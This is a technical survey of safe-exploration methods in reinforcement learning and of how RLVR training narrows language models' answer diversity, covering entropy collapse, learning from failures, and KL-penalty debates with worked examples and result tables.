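Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter argue that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment must try everything, and so will meet any trap. Two worlds might look identical until the agent presses a certain button. In one, the button brings a large reward at every later step, and in the other it destroys the agent. An agent that never presses the button is not optimal in the first world, so an agent guaranteed to become optimal there must eventually press it. Since the second world looks the same up to that point, the agent will press the button there too. The guarantee still holds after the agent's destruction, but only trivially, because no policy could do better from then on.

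The argument applies only to agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in both worlds. SafeOpt avoids the trap because it aims only for the best setting in the region it can certify as safe. An agent that refuses to press unknown buttons gives up the reward in the first world to survive in the second, just as the agent on the line gives up whatever lies beyond 4. Ordinary training methods such as PPO are not guaranteed to produce optimal agents in every environment, so the argument does not show that every agent trained with them will meet every trap.

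The argument also assumes that the agent can learn about the button only by pressing it, which is its weakest premise in practice because developers usually know something about the environment. The agent could tell the two worlds apart using a manual, a simulator, a camera, another robot's accident or a person who blocks the action. But such knowledge can be wrong. An agent that assumes too small a Lipschitz constant would certify the dangerous stretch of the line as safe and get no warning before testing it.

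### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

SafeOpt works best when there are few settings to adjust, but a neural-network policy may have millions. In *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the agent instead learns a model of how its actions change its surroundings. It keeps track of all the models that fit the data so far, and it counts a policy as safe only if the policy's expected total cost stays within the limit under the worst of these models.

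At first, the agent ignores the task's reward and follows the safe policies expected to visit the states its models are most uncertain about. It then pursues reward, which in the practical version means choosing the safe policy with the highest reward under the most favourable model.

Suppose the cost limit is 2. A bold policy would earn between 5 and 9 points at a cost between 1 and 3, and a cautious one between 4 and 6 points at a cost between 0 and 1. The bold policy could earn more on an optimistic estimate, but its cost might be as high as 3, so the agent uses the cautious one. If data from the cautious policy narrow the estimate of the bold policy's cost to between 1 and 1.8, the agent can switch.

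As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the limit in every episode and gets close to the best policy it can reach by expanding its safe set a given number of times. They assume at least one policy that is safe from the start, limits on how sharply costs and the environment's behaviour can change, and a model with reliable uncertainty estimates. The limit applies only to the expected total cost, so individual rollouts may still exceed it.

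ActSafe incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration when As and colleagues used it with Gaussian processes to control a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The same algorithm without pessimism incurred safety costs but reached a higher reward. Because the two versions differed only in pessimism, this is good evidence that pessimism improved safety and lowered performance.

ActSafe was tested on tasks in which a simulated robot sees through a camera. These tasks required neural networks, which are useless as a safety model before training. The researchers therefore gave every method a warm-up of 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total data, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour, which they compare to collecting data under supervision. The results are therefore evidence about safety only after the warm-up. In that period, ActSafe behaved unsafely much less than the other methods but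 scored slightly below one of them, an earlier algorithm called LAMBDA.

As and colleagues also made some tasks harder by removing the rewards that guide the robot towards its goal. ActSafe did far better on these tasks than a version that pursued only the task's reward, and it exceeded the safety limit only once.

### A critic that overestimates danger

Bharadhwaj and colleagues don't start from a safe policy, and they accept that some failures will happen. They train a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the probability of failure after each action, to overestimate that probability. Before acting, the agent samples up to 100 actions from its policy and rejects any whose estimated risk is too high. If it rejects them all, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

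The critic has to judge a policy that keeps changing, so the method also limits how far each update can move the policy. The resulting bound shows how safety depends on this limit:

P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ) γ ε/(1−γ)².

Here χ is the allowed failure probability, ζ is the sampling error, Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the danger, and γ is the discount factor. δ is the largest allowed KL divergence between successive policies, and ε measures how much the new policy could change the risk in any state. A smaller δ tightens the bound but limits how much each update can improve the policy.

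The bound can be too loose to be useful. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and ε at 0.1, the last term alone is about 140, while the probability being bounded can't exceed 1. For the bound to be informative, the critic's overestimate would have to cancel nearly all of that term. So the experiments are better evidence for the method than the formula is.

On simulated tasks including steering around traps, pushing a block and walking on four legs, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe methods and earned similar or higher rewards. The walking robot started with a controller that could already keep it standing. A stricter threshold χ reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with a threshold of zero, the agents had quite a few failures early on because the critic's first estimates were poor.

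### Starting from a cautious policy

An agent can avoid many early failures by starting with a safe policy, even if that policy performs poorly. Developers can train one in a simulator or on stored data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such a policy as a fallback in a method called SOOPER. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the agent switches to the fallback policy.

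For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. It can take its next action if the pessimistic estimate for that action is 5, but not if it is 7. With more data, the estimate may fall from 7 to 5, which would allow the agent to take the action. A fallback that took over whenever it was available would be safe but would prevent this kind of improvement. Daoudi, Robu and colleagues (2023) similarly note in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* that agents that strictly follow a guide's actions start well but cannot overcome a bad guide.

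SOOPER trains its new policy inside its learned model of the world, where unsafe actions do no harm. The simulated rollout ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over in reality, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have collected from there. The agent therefore does better by finding safe routes that yield more reward than this estimate. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model's predictions are uncertain.

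Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its budget in every episode and its average loss per episode compared with the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. This goes further than SafeOpt's guarantee, but the two define safety differently. SafeOpt must never test a setting below the threshold, whereas SOOPER limits the expected total cost, so it could pass through high-cost states if that total stayed within the budget. SOOPER also needs a cautious policy that stays within the budget in every world the agent initially considers possible and is a safe enough fallback from every state. A policy trained in an inaccurate simulator may not meet that condition.

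The researchers tested this by training cautious policies in simulations whose physics differed from the test environment's. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning on all five tasks and matched or beat every other method that did so. The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting with a cautious policy from a simulator and continuing to learn on the real car. Over five runs, the car satisfied the safety constraint throughout and ended up with about twice the cautious policy's reward.

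## Rewarding success and punishing failure in language models

Like the race car, a language model starts reinforcement learning with a policy that already works fairly well. It doesn't need the car's safeguards, because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem harms nobody and developers can let the model fail millions of times. The range of answers it tries usually shrinks anyway, mostly from rewarding success rather than punishing failure.

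The evidence comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests on the model's code.

### Entropy collapse

When RLVR rewards a method that gave a right answer, the model uses that method more and tries others less, so the others are less likely to be rewarded. The policy's entropy often falls close to zero, which researchers call *entropy collapse*.

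Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming without an entropy bonus or a closeness penalty. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then drifted towards zero, while accuracy on validation problems rose quickly and levelled off. The first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted on average for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain. The last 1,600 accounted for less than 7% of the accuracy gain.

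Jin and colleagues found that a model can also become overconfident. Before training, their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model generally gave right answers a higher probability than wrong ones. After training with GRPO, both kinds of answer were more probable and the gap between them was narrower. Both changes were stronger when the researchers deliberately lowered entropy and weaker when they used an entropy bonus.

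In GRPO, a group of attempts that all score the same provides no training signal, and these groups become more common as a model improves. If a model makes eight attempts at each problem and succeeds half the time, fewer than 1% of its groups have identical scores. That share rises to 43% at a success rate of 90%, and to 92% at 99%. A model that always succeeds by the same method therefore gets no signal to change, even if it could once use three other methods.

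### A law relating entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve described their runs:

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on the validation problems, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are fitted numbers. If the curve holds, accuracy can't rise above b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero.

Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.6. The model's accuracy would be 33% at an entropy of 1, 44% at 0.5 and 49% at 0.1. The ceiling is 50%, so a model whose entropy has fallen to 0.1 can gain only one more percentage point, however long it trains.

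Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first 36 training steps of models from the Qwen2.5 family and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The values of a and b changed smoothly with model size. Replacing GRPO with either of two other algorithms did not change the curve.

Entropy and accuracy both change as training proceeds, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. The curve therefore does not prove that a model must give up entropy to gain accuracy. It also describes only training without measures to maintain entropy. Cui and colleagues note that other researchers have seen different patterns with other models or with off-policy data, so the law may not be universal.

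Jin and colleagues compared training with and without an adjustable entropy bonus, and their results suggest that the ceiling isn't fixed. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model trained with the bonus succeeded on 34.0% of its attempts and the one trained without it on 31.4%. Across all their variants of GRPO, entropy after training ranged from 0.015 to 0.88, but average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks ranged only from 42.2% to 45.7%.

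Low entropy can be useful in the short run. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for low entropy without checking its answers. This could work if the model's most confident answers are the most likely to be right, as they generally were in Jin and colleagues' untrained model. But such training cannot correct a model that is confidently wrong.

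### Which updates narrow a policy

Suppose a model has three possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of about 0.90. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each token, called a *logit*. Raising a token's logit makes that token more likely relative to the others.

Zhu and colleagues work out how one reward changes the logits in a simplified form of policy-gradient training. If the model samples a token with probability p and the answer is right, the token's logit rises in proportion to p(1 − p). Every other token's logit falls in proportion to p × q, where q is that token's probability. Punishing a wrong answer has the opposite effect on each logit.

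With a step size of 1, rewarding the 0.6 token raises its logit by 0.24 and lowers the others by 0.18 and 0.06. The new probabilities are 0.689, 0.226 and 0.085, and entropy falls to 0.80. The table gives the entropy after one reward or one punishment for each token.

| Token the model samples | Entropy after a reward | Entropy after a punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Probability 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
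| Probability 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Punishment can therefore narrow a policy too. Punishing the token with probability 0.1 makes it rarer, and most of the probability it loses goes to the most likely token. But the model samples that most likely token 60% of the time. Entropy after one update averages 0.86 if training rewards the sampled token and 0.91 if training punishes it.

Jin and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO. They identify tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse, because likely tokens make up most of the model's successful answers and each success makes them more likely.

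Cui and colleagues give a more general formula, for a policy that stores a separate logit for every action in every state:

change in H ≈ −η × Cov(ln π(a|s), π(a|s) × A(s,a)).

Here η is the step size, π(a|s) is the probability of action a, A(s,a) is its advantage, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy falls when the likely actions also do better than average.

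In the example, if only the token with probability 0.6 leads to a right answer, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.6. The advantages are therefore 0.4 for that token and −0.6 for the others. The covariance is about 0.08, so the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.08 at a step size of 1. The exact fall is 0.10. If only the token with probability 0.1 is right, the covariance is about −0.02 and entropy rises by 0.02, so rewarding success raises entropy when the successful token was unlikely.

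When Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the covariance between the probability of the model's actions and their advantage stayed positive throughout and closely followed the rate at which entropy fell. It was highest on easy problems, which suggests that much of the loss of entropy comes from problems the model can already solve.

### Training on only successes or only failures

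Zhu and colleagues tested reward and punishment separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark. In one version the model learned only from its correct answers, each scored +1, and in another only from its incorrect answers, each scored −1. They also trained both models with ordinary PPO and GRPO, which use both kinds of answer.

They then measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, on the MATH test set and two sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and AMC23. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent.

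| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

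The model that learned only from failures, with no reward for right answers, had single-attempt accuracy close to that of the models trained with PPO and GRPO. It matched or beat the base model at every k from 1 to 256, and its entropy on test problems stayed close to the base model's throughout training.

Learning only from successes also improved single-attempt accuracy, but entropy fell quickly and extra attempts helped much less. Zhu and colleagues say the trained model fell below the base model when given more than 8 attempts, although the point varied by benchmark. On MATH, it was already behind at four attempts. On AIME 2025, the two models were within a point of each other from 8 to 128 attempts, and at 256 the trained model solved 13 of the 30 problems while the base model solved 14. The gap of nearly six points on MATH is much stronger evidence that the trained model falls behind.

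Qwen3-4B can be run with or without a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length. The researchers trained and tested it in non-thinking mode to see whether training could bring out ability the model was known to have. Learning only from failures gave a pass@1 of 94.0% on MATH, close to the 94.5% the model achieves in thinking mode. GRPO reached 93.9%. Learning only from successes brought no improvement and made pass@k significantly worse on MATH and AMC23. The researchers measured pass@k for this model only up to 64 attempts.

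The PPO and GRPO runs used a small closeness penalty and the other two versions did not, so differences between those pairs may partly reflect the penalty. This does not affect the comparison of successes with failures.

When Zhu and colleagues trained a model on its failures alone, its performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. They avoided this decline by including successes at one-tenth of their normal weight. The model trained on this mixture matched PPO's 76.6% on MATH at one attempt and solved 17 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, one more than when trained on failures alone.

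Jin and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different training problems, dividing the tokens by their GRPO advantages, and their results agree well with the earlier one. The base model's pass@64 averaged 68.4% over five mathematics benchmarks. Training on tokens with zero or positive advantage left it at 67.7%, while training on tokens with zero or negative advantage raised it to 73.5%.

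But the same experiment also tested the models on programming and instruction following, which they had not practised. On these tasks, the base model averaged 55.3% within 64 attempts, the model that learned from successes averaged 52.5%, and the one that learned from failures averaged 44.3%. The model with by far the highest entropy, 0.88, lost the most ability outside mathematics, so spreading probability over more tokens does not help unless those tokens lead to useful answers.

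### Why punishment doesn't paralyse a language model

Penalties taught simulated robots to stand still or shuffle near their starting point. These robots began with no skill, so when they stopped doing one thing, they had learned nothing better to do instead. A language model that stops giving one answer can give others it learned from text before reinforcement learning began.

Punishment uses that knowledge because it raises the other logits in proportion to their tokens' probabilities. In the example, punishing the 0.6 token raises the logit of the 0.3 token by 0.18 and the logit of the 0.1 token by only 0.06. An entropy bonus of the same strength would raise them by 0.09 and 0.14, and so would favour the less probable token.

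Punishment also has little effect on tokens to which the model assigns high probability. A token with a probability of 0.99 loses only about 0.01 from its logit when it appears in a wrong answer, compared with 0.24 for a token with a probability of 0.6. This protects ordinary grammar, which appears in both right and wrong answers. Punishment for a mistake ends once the model no longer makes it.

The scoring rules matter too. A robot could avoid its penalty by doing nothing, but the model in Zhu and colleagues' experiments had no safe option, because every answer that wasn't right scored −1. If a model could score 0 by saying "I don't know", it would do better to decline a problem that it solved 30% of the time, since trying would score −0.4 on average.

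Punishment is much less useful when the model has no good alternative. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.9, another with probability 0.0999 and the right one with probability 0.0001. Punishing the most common answer raises the other wrong answer's logit by about 0.09 and the right answer's by 0.00009. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe punishment as refining what the model knows, not adding new behaviour. They studied mainly Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning, and leave open whether weaker models would benefit as much.

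Punishing a whole answer for one mistake can also discourage good reasoning. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong answers from training and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. GRPO gives every token in a failed answer the same negative advantage, so it makes these correct openings less likely along with the errors.

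To test whether the openings were worth keeping, Liu and colleagues had a model attempt each AIME 2025 problem 32 times. They cut off each wrong answer just before its first error and had the model continue from there 32 times. For 8 of the 30 problems, all 32 original attempts failed but at least one continuation succeeded. However, each of these problems could receive up to 1,024 continuations, so some of the successes may simply reflect the extra attempts.

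Their training method uses a separate model to find the first error in each attempt, gives a partial reward for the steps before it, and discourages only what comes after. The language model can therefore still learn from a group of attempts that all fail, as long as at least one contains correct steps before its first error. In a simplified model of reasoning with H steps and few correct paths, they prove that ordinary rewards need at least about 2^H/H samples to learn a nearly optimal policy, while theirs need at most about H. For 20 steps, that is roughly 52,000 samples against 20, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the first error is found correctly, which a real model won't always do.

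### How lost diversity spreads to unsolved problems

GRPO can narrow the range of answers a model tries on problems it always gets wrong, because all problems share one neural network. An update that makes the model favor fewer answers to an easy problem can have the same effect on a hard one. If each problem had its own policy, GRPO's rewards would leave the policies for the always-failed problems unchanged, and the answers to them would stay as varied as the base model's.

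Song and colleagues use this to explain why their trained models gave fewer different answers than the base models, even to unsolved problems. They call the effect the *transfer of diversity degradation*. The closeness penalty in these runs is an unlikely cause, since it pulls the model back towards the base model.

The loss also affected how many training problems the models solved. At first they solved new problems faster than the base models, because training quickly made likely solutions more likely. The rate then dropped, and by the end of training they had solved fewer problems in total than the base models did with the same number of attempts. Average accuracy rose while the chance of solving new problems fell, so a developer tracking only average accuracy would have missed the decline.

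Unlike the robot that gives up on a ledge after a few falls, the language model may stop trying an approach to a hard problem without ever having tested it on that problem, because a different approach worked on easy ones.

### Does training shrink what a model can solve?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably, with some loss of range. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Zhu and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that RLVR mainly shifts a model towards high-reward answers, and that the trained models gained less from additional attempts than the base models did.

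Cui and colleagues agree that a model has a ceiling if its entropy runs out, but they attribute this to how entropy behaves in language models, not to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning. In their view, a developer could raise the ceiling by keeping entropy from collapsing.

The size and even the direction of the effect vary between benchmarks. In Zhu and colleagues' results, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 1.4 points below its base model on MATH at 256 attempts and 2.5 points below it on AMC23, but 3.3 points above it on AIME 2025. These differences are small, and the one on AIME 2025 amounts to a single problem.

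Jin and colleagues' GRPO model raised average pass@64 in mathematics from its base model's 68.4% to 71.3%. The gain came mostly from AIME 2025, where pass@64 rose from 33.3% to 56.7%, while on a 500-problem selection from MATH it fell from 95.6% to 90.8%. Programming improved from 30.2% to 34.6%, but instruction following dropped from 80.5% to 70.4%.

Details of the training procedure can matter as much as the choice to use reinforcement learning. That GRPO model was updated four times on each batch of answers. Training with one update per batch, so that every update used fresh answers, raised average pass@64 in mathematics by another three points, to 74.4%, but slightly lowered single-attempt accuracy, from 45.0% to 44.1%. Comparing one trained model with one base model therefore can't show whether RLVR in general narrows the range of problems models can solve.

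The disagreement is partly about what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem. Reinforcement learning doesn't normally reduce the probability of a solution to exactly zero. If a model finds a solution once in 100 attempts, it has a 92% chance of finding it within 256 attempts. If training reduces the rate to once in 1,000, the chance falls to 23%, and most users would never see the solution even though the model can still produce it.

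For exploration, the fall in a solution's probability matters more than whether the solution is still possible. A solution that appears once in 100 attempts turns up in about 8% of groups of eight, where GRPO can reward it. If its rate falls to once in 1,000 attempts, it turns up in only 0.8% of groups, so further training has far fewer opportunities to recover it.

The experiments on successes and failures suggest that learning from checked answers does not inevitably cause the loss. In mathematics, learning from failures alone improved accuracy without reducing pass@256. Liu and colleagues report in 2026 that rewarding correct openings improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k over ordinary RLVR on several reasoning benchmarks. Because that comparison is with other trained models, it is weaker evidence on whether training can extend what the base model could do.

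### Remedies and their results

A fixed entropy bonus is the traditional remedy, but it is hard to tune. Jin and colleagues report that a large bonus makes entropy rise rapidly and a small one has no effect. The adjustable version they tested, from *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), applies the bonus only when entropy is below a chosen level and increases its weight for as long as entropy stays there.

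Cui and colleagues instead try to preserve exploration by restricting updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. One of their methods, Clip-Cov, leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update. The other, KL-Cov, applies a closeness penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance.

According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source reinforcement learning library, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov raised average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.6% with GRPO, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov, while a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8%, 50.3% and 52.2%. When GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times higher. The gains were largest on the hardest problems, with KL-Cov raising the larger model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 16.2% to 30.8%. Clip-Cov did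 slightly worse than GRPO on one benchmark, AMC, at both sizes.

Jin and colleagues compared these remedies with others on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found smaller benefits. Their own method, positive-advantage reweighting, reduces the weight of tokens with positive advantages when entropy is below a target and restores it when entropy is above the target. They also tried randomly leaving out a small share of those tokens. The table gives average scores in per cent, where "other tasks" are programming and instruction following.

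| Training | Entropy | Mathematics, average accuracy | Mathematics, pass@64 | Other tasks, average accuracy | Other tasks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 | 52.5 |
| Adjustable entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 18.0 | 51.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 19.5 | 51.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 19.2 | 51.6 |
| Randomly leaving out tokens | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 | 19.8 | 51.9 |
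| Positive-advantage reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 19.4 | 50.0 |

In mathematics, every remedy improved pass@64 by about 2 to 4.5 points. Average accuracy barely changed, except with KL-Cov, which lowered it by 1.5 points. On the other tasks, every remedy did slightly worse than plain GRPO on both measures. Leaving out tokens at random produced much of the improvement in pass@64, which suggests that weakening rewards for success matters more than choosing the tokens carefully.

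The two sets of results conflict on whether KL-Cov improves average accuracy. Jin and colleagues started from a model specialised in mathematics, while Cui and colleagues used general models. The largest gains were in a 32-billion-parameter model that Jin and colleagues did not test. The remedies may work better when the model has more to learn.

Some methods that use entropy do not preserve it. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that entropy is high at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checks its own work. Its method therefore adds an entropy term to each token's advantage. When Jin and colleagues tested a method of this kind, average accuracy in mathematics rose slightly, to 45.5%, but entropy ended at 0.017, a little lower than with plain GRPO. A likely reason is that a larger advantage raises the probability of the sampled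 token, even where entropy had been high.

Song and colleagues reward variety in final answers instead of in tokens. A simple bonus for rare answers didn't reliably improve test results, so they subtracted a constant, b, which penalizes familiar answers. The bonus is 1/√N − b, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that problem. With b at 0.5, an answer given once earns 0.5, one given four times earns nothing, and one given 16 times loses 0.25. If every answer in a group is correct, the method switches the bonus off so that it doesn't penalize the model for correct answers.

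They also tried penalising answers that appear more than once in the same group. The table shows how many different answers a 7-billion-parameter model gave in eight attempts at a training problem.

| Training | Solved problems | Unsolved problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 | 2.88 |
| Bonus for rarely seen answers | 2.27 | 4.86 | 2.93 |
| Penalty for repeats within a group | 2.28 | 5.39 | 3.23 |

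The penalty for repeats increased variety by about 12% on unsolved problems and did not change it on solved ones. These figures come from two training runs per method. On test problems, both methods had higher pass@k than plain GRPO at nearly every k from 1 to 32. They also reduced the decline in pass@k that sometimes occurred during long GRPO training.

The bonus for rarely seen answers was better for exploration during training, when the model solved more problems and tried more answers in total, but the penalty for repeats gave more varied answers at the end. Song and colleagues explain the difference with two extreme cases. A model could earn the bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times in a group, which adds to its experience but makes the group uniform. It could avoid the penalty by repeating one set of eight different wrong answers on every pass through the training problems,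 so that each group is varied but the model explores nothing new.

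## Keeping a model close to its starting point

Penalizing a model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training, helps preserve the variety of answers that the reference gives. The penalty also discourages answers that the reference rarely gives, including ones that would earn more reward.

### What the penalty aims for

Training with the penalty maximises

E[R(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

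where R(y) is the reward for answer y, β is the weight of the penalty, and the KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's own answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must equal R(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Hence

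π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constant cancels when we compare two answers. The odds between them are their odds under the reference, multiplied by exp(reward gap/β).

If two answers earn the same reward and the reference gives one of them 30 times as often as the other, the best policy does too. If one answer earns 1 point more than the other and β = 0.1, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A wrong answer that was as common as the right one in the reference then appears about once in 22,000 attempts.

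Now suppose the reference gives a mediocre answer half the time and a better one, worth 1 point more, once in a million attempts. Even with the factor of 22,000, the better answer appears only about once for every 23 appearances of the mediocre one after training. It would be the more common answer if β were below about 0.076, and at 0.04, the weight in *DeepSeekMath*, it would be 144,000 times as common as the mediocre one.

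All of this describes the best policy, which training may never reach. A model that makes 64 attempts at the question on each of 100 passes through the data has a 0.6% chance of producing the one-in-a-million answer at least once. A lower β changes how much the answer would be rewarded, net of the penalty, but the model still has to produce it by chance. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, attribute part of this difficulty to the penalty, which they argue stabilises training but limits exploration by keeping the policy close to its starting model.

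Keeping a model close to a reference policy can hurt learning in control tasks too. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) compares reference policies that had the same average actions, good enough for 60% of the best performance, and differed only in how much their actions varied. As that variation shrank towards zero, the penalty and the updates grew explosively, and learning slowed or failed. When a reference policy's actions barely vary, any departure from them incurs a huge penalty, even if it improves performance.

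### Whether the penalty prevents collapse

*Mode collapse* means a model puts nearly all its probability on one or a few of several good answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents it. If the reference gives every answer some probability, the best policy does too, because an exponential is never zero.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula and reach the opposite conclusion. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, the best policy gives the better answer more than 2.6 × 10^43 times as often. The worse answer is still possible in the sense of the proof, but it will never appear in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as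 diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a checker that makes mistakes. Without a penalty, the share of bad answers goes to 0 or 1. Any penalty weight β above zero stops it in between, but if β is small enough, the share can still end up arbitrarily close to 1.

Researchers also disagree about which KL divergence to use. The formula above uses *reverse KL*, which averages over the trained model's answers. *Forward KL* averages over the reference's answers and is reputed to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the choice matters less than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that forward KL also lets one strategy take almost all the probability when the reward gap is large relative to β.

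Forward and reverse KL can leave very different amounts of probability on a worse answer. If two answers are equally likely at the start and differ by 1 point in reward, with β at 0.1, forward KL leaves the worse one 4.8% of the probability and reverse KL leaves it 0.005%. A strategy at 4.8% still appears in about a third of groups of eight attempts. This supports the view of Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) that neglecting other divergences is an oversight. When rewards are equal, both kinds of KL give the same best policy because both keep the reference's odds.

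### Why equally good answers drift apart

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. They used a range of penalty weights and several seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

The formula doesn't predict this collapse. Under it, the odds of 1 versus 2 are the same as in the base model at any β, so a run that starts out giving both answers should keep giving both. To explain the collapse, we have to look at how training approaches the best policy and whether it gets there.

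Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer one explanation. They study a policy that stores a logit for each final answer and follows the exact gradient of average reward, with no sampling noise. The odds between answers i and j then change at the rate

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i A_i − p_j A_j,

where p is an answer's current probability and A its advantage. Because each advantage is multiplied by the answer's own probability, a common answer gets a bigger push than an equally good rare one.

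Suppose a model gives one right answer 30% of the time, a second right answer 10% of the time, and a single wrong answer the other 60%. Both right answers have an advantage of 0.6, so their pushes are 0.18 and 0.06. If we follow the equation until the wrong answer falls to 1%, the odds between the right answers grow from 3 to 1 to about 24 to 1. Sinha and colleagues call this growth exponential, which is too strong when rewards are equal, because the advantages shrink as wrong answers disappear. When the wrong answer falls to 0.1%, the odds reach only about 74 to 1.

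They also say that the equation holds regardless of KL regularization, as long as the objective remains expected return. But adding a closeness penalty changes the objective. The penalty resists more strongly the further the odds move from the reference's, and the best policy in this example would be back at 3 to 1. Later in the paper they qualify the claim, saying that the penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning.

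The second explanation is chance. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that an ideal update, which adjusts the answers' probabilities directly, multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. Real updates use a finite sample of answers. To isolate the effect of sampling, Huang and colleagues gave a model a reward of 1 for every answer. The average update is then zero, but they prove that entropy still falls on average, under a condition on how entropy curves between updates. Penalising every answer equally has the same long-run effect.

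In a simplified example of this, a model starts with two equally good and equally likely answers, and after each round it adopts the proportions in its last ten samples. The chance that two sampled answers differ falls by a tenth per round on average, from 50% to 17% after ten rounds. Once an answer is lost, nothing in the rewards would bring it back. Comparing each reward with an average, as GRPO does, reduces the noise, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments it slowed the loss of entropy.

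The positions differ mostly in what they analyse.

| Argument | Penalty in the objective? | What it analyses | Two equally rewarded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* | Yes | Best policy | Both stay possible |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Yes | Best policy | Keep the reference's odds |
| Sinha and colleagues | No | Exact gradient training | The commoner one pulls ahead |
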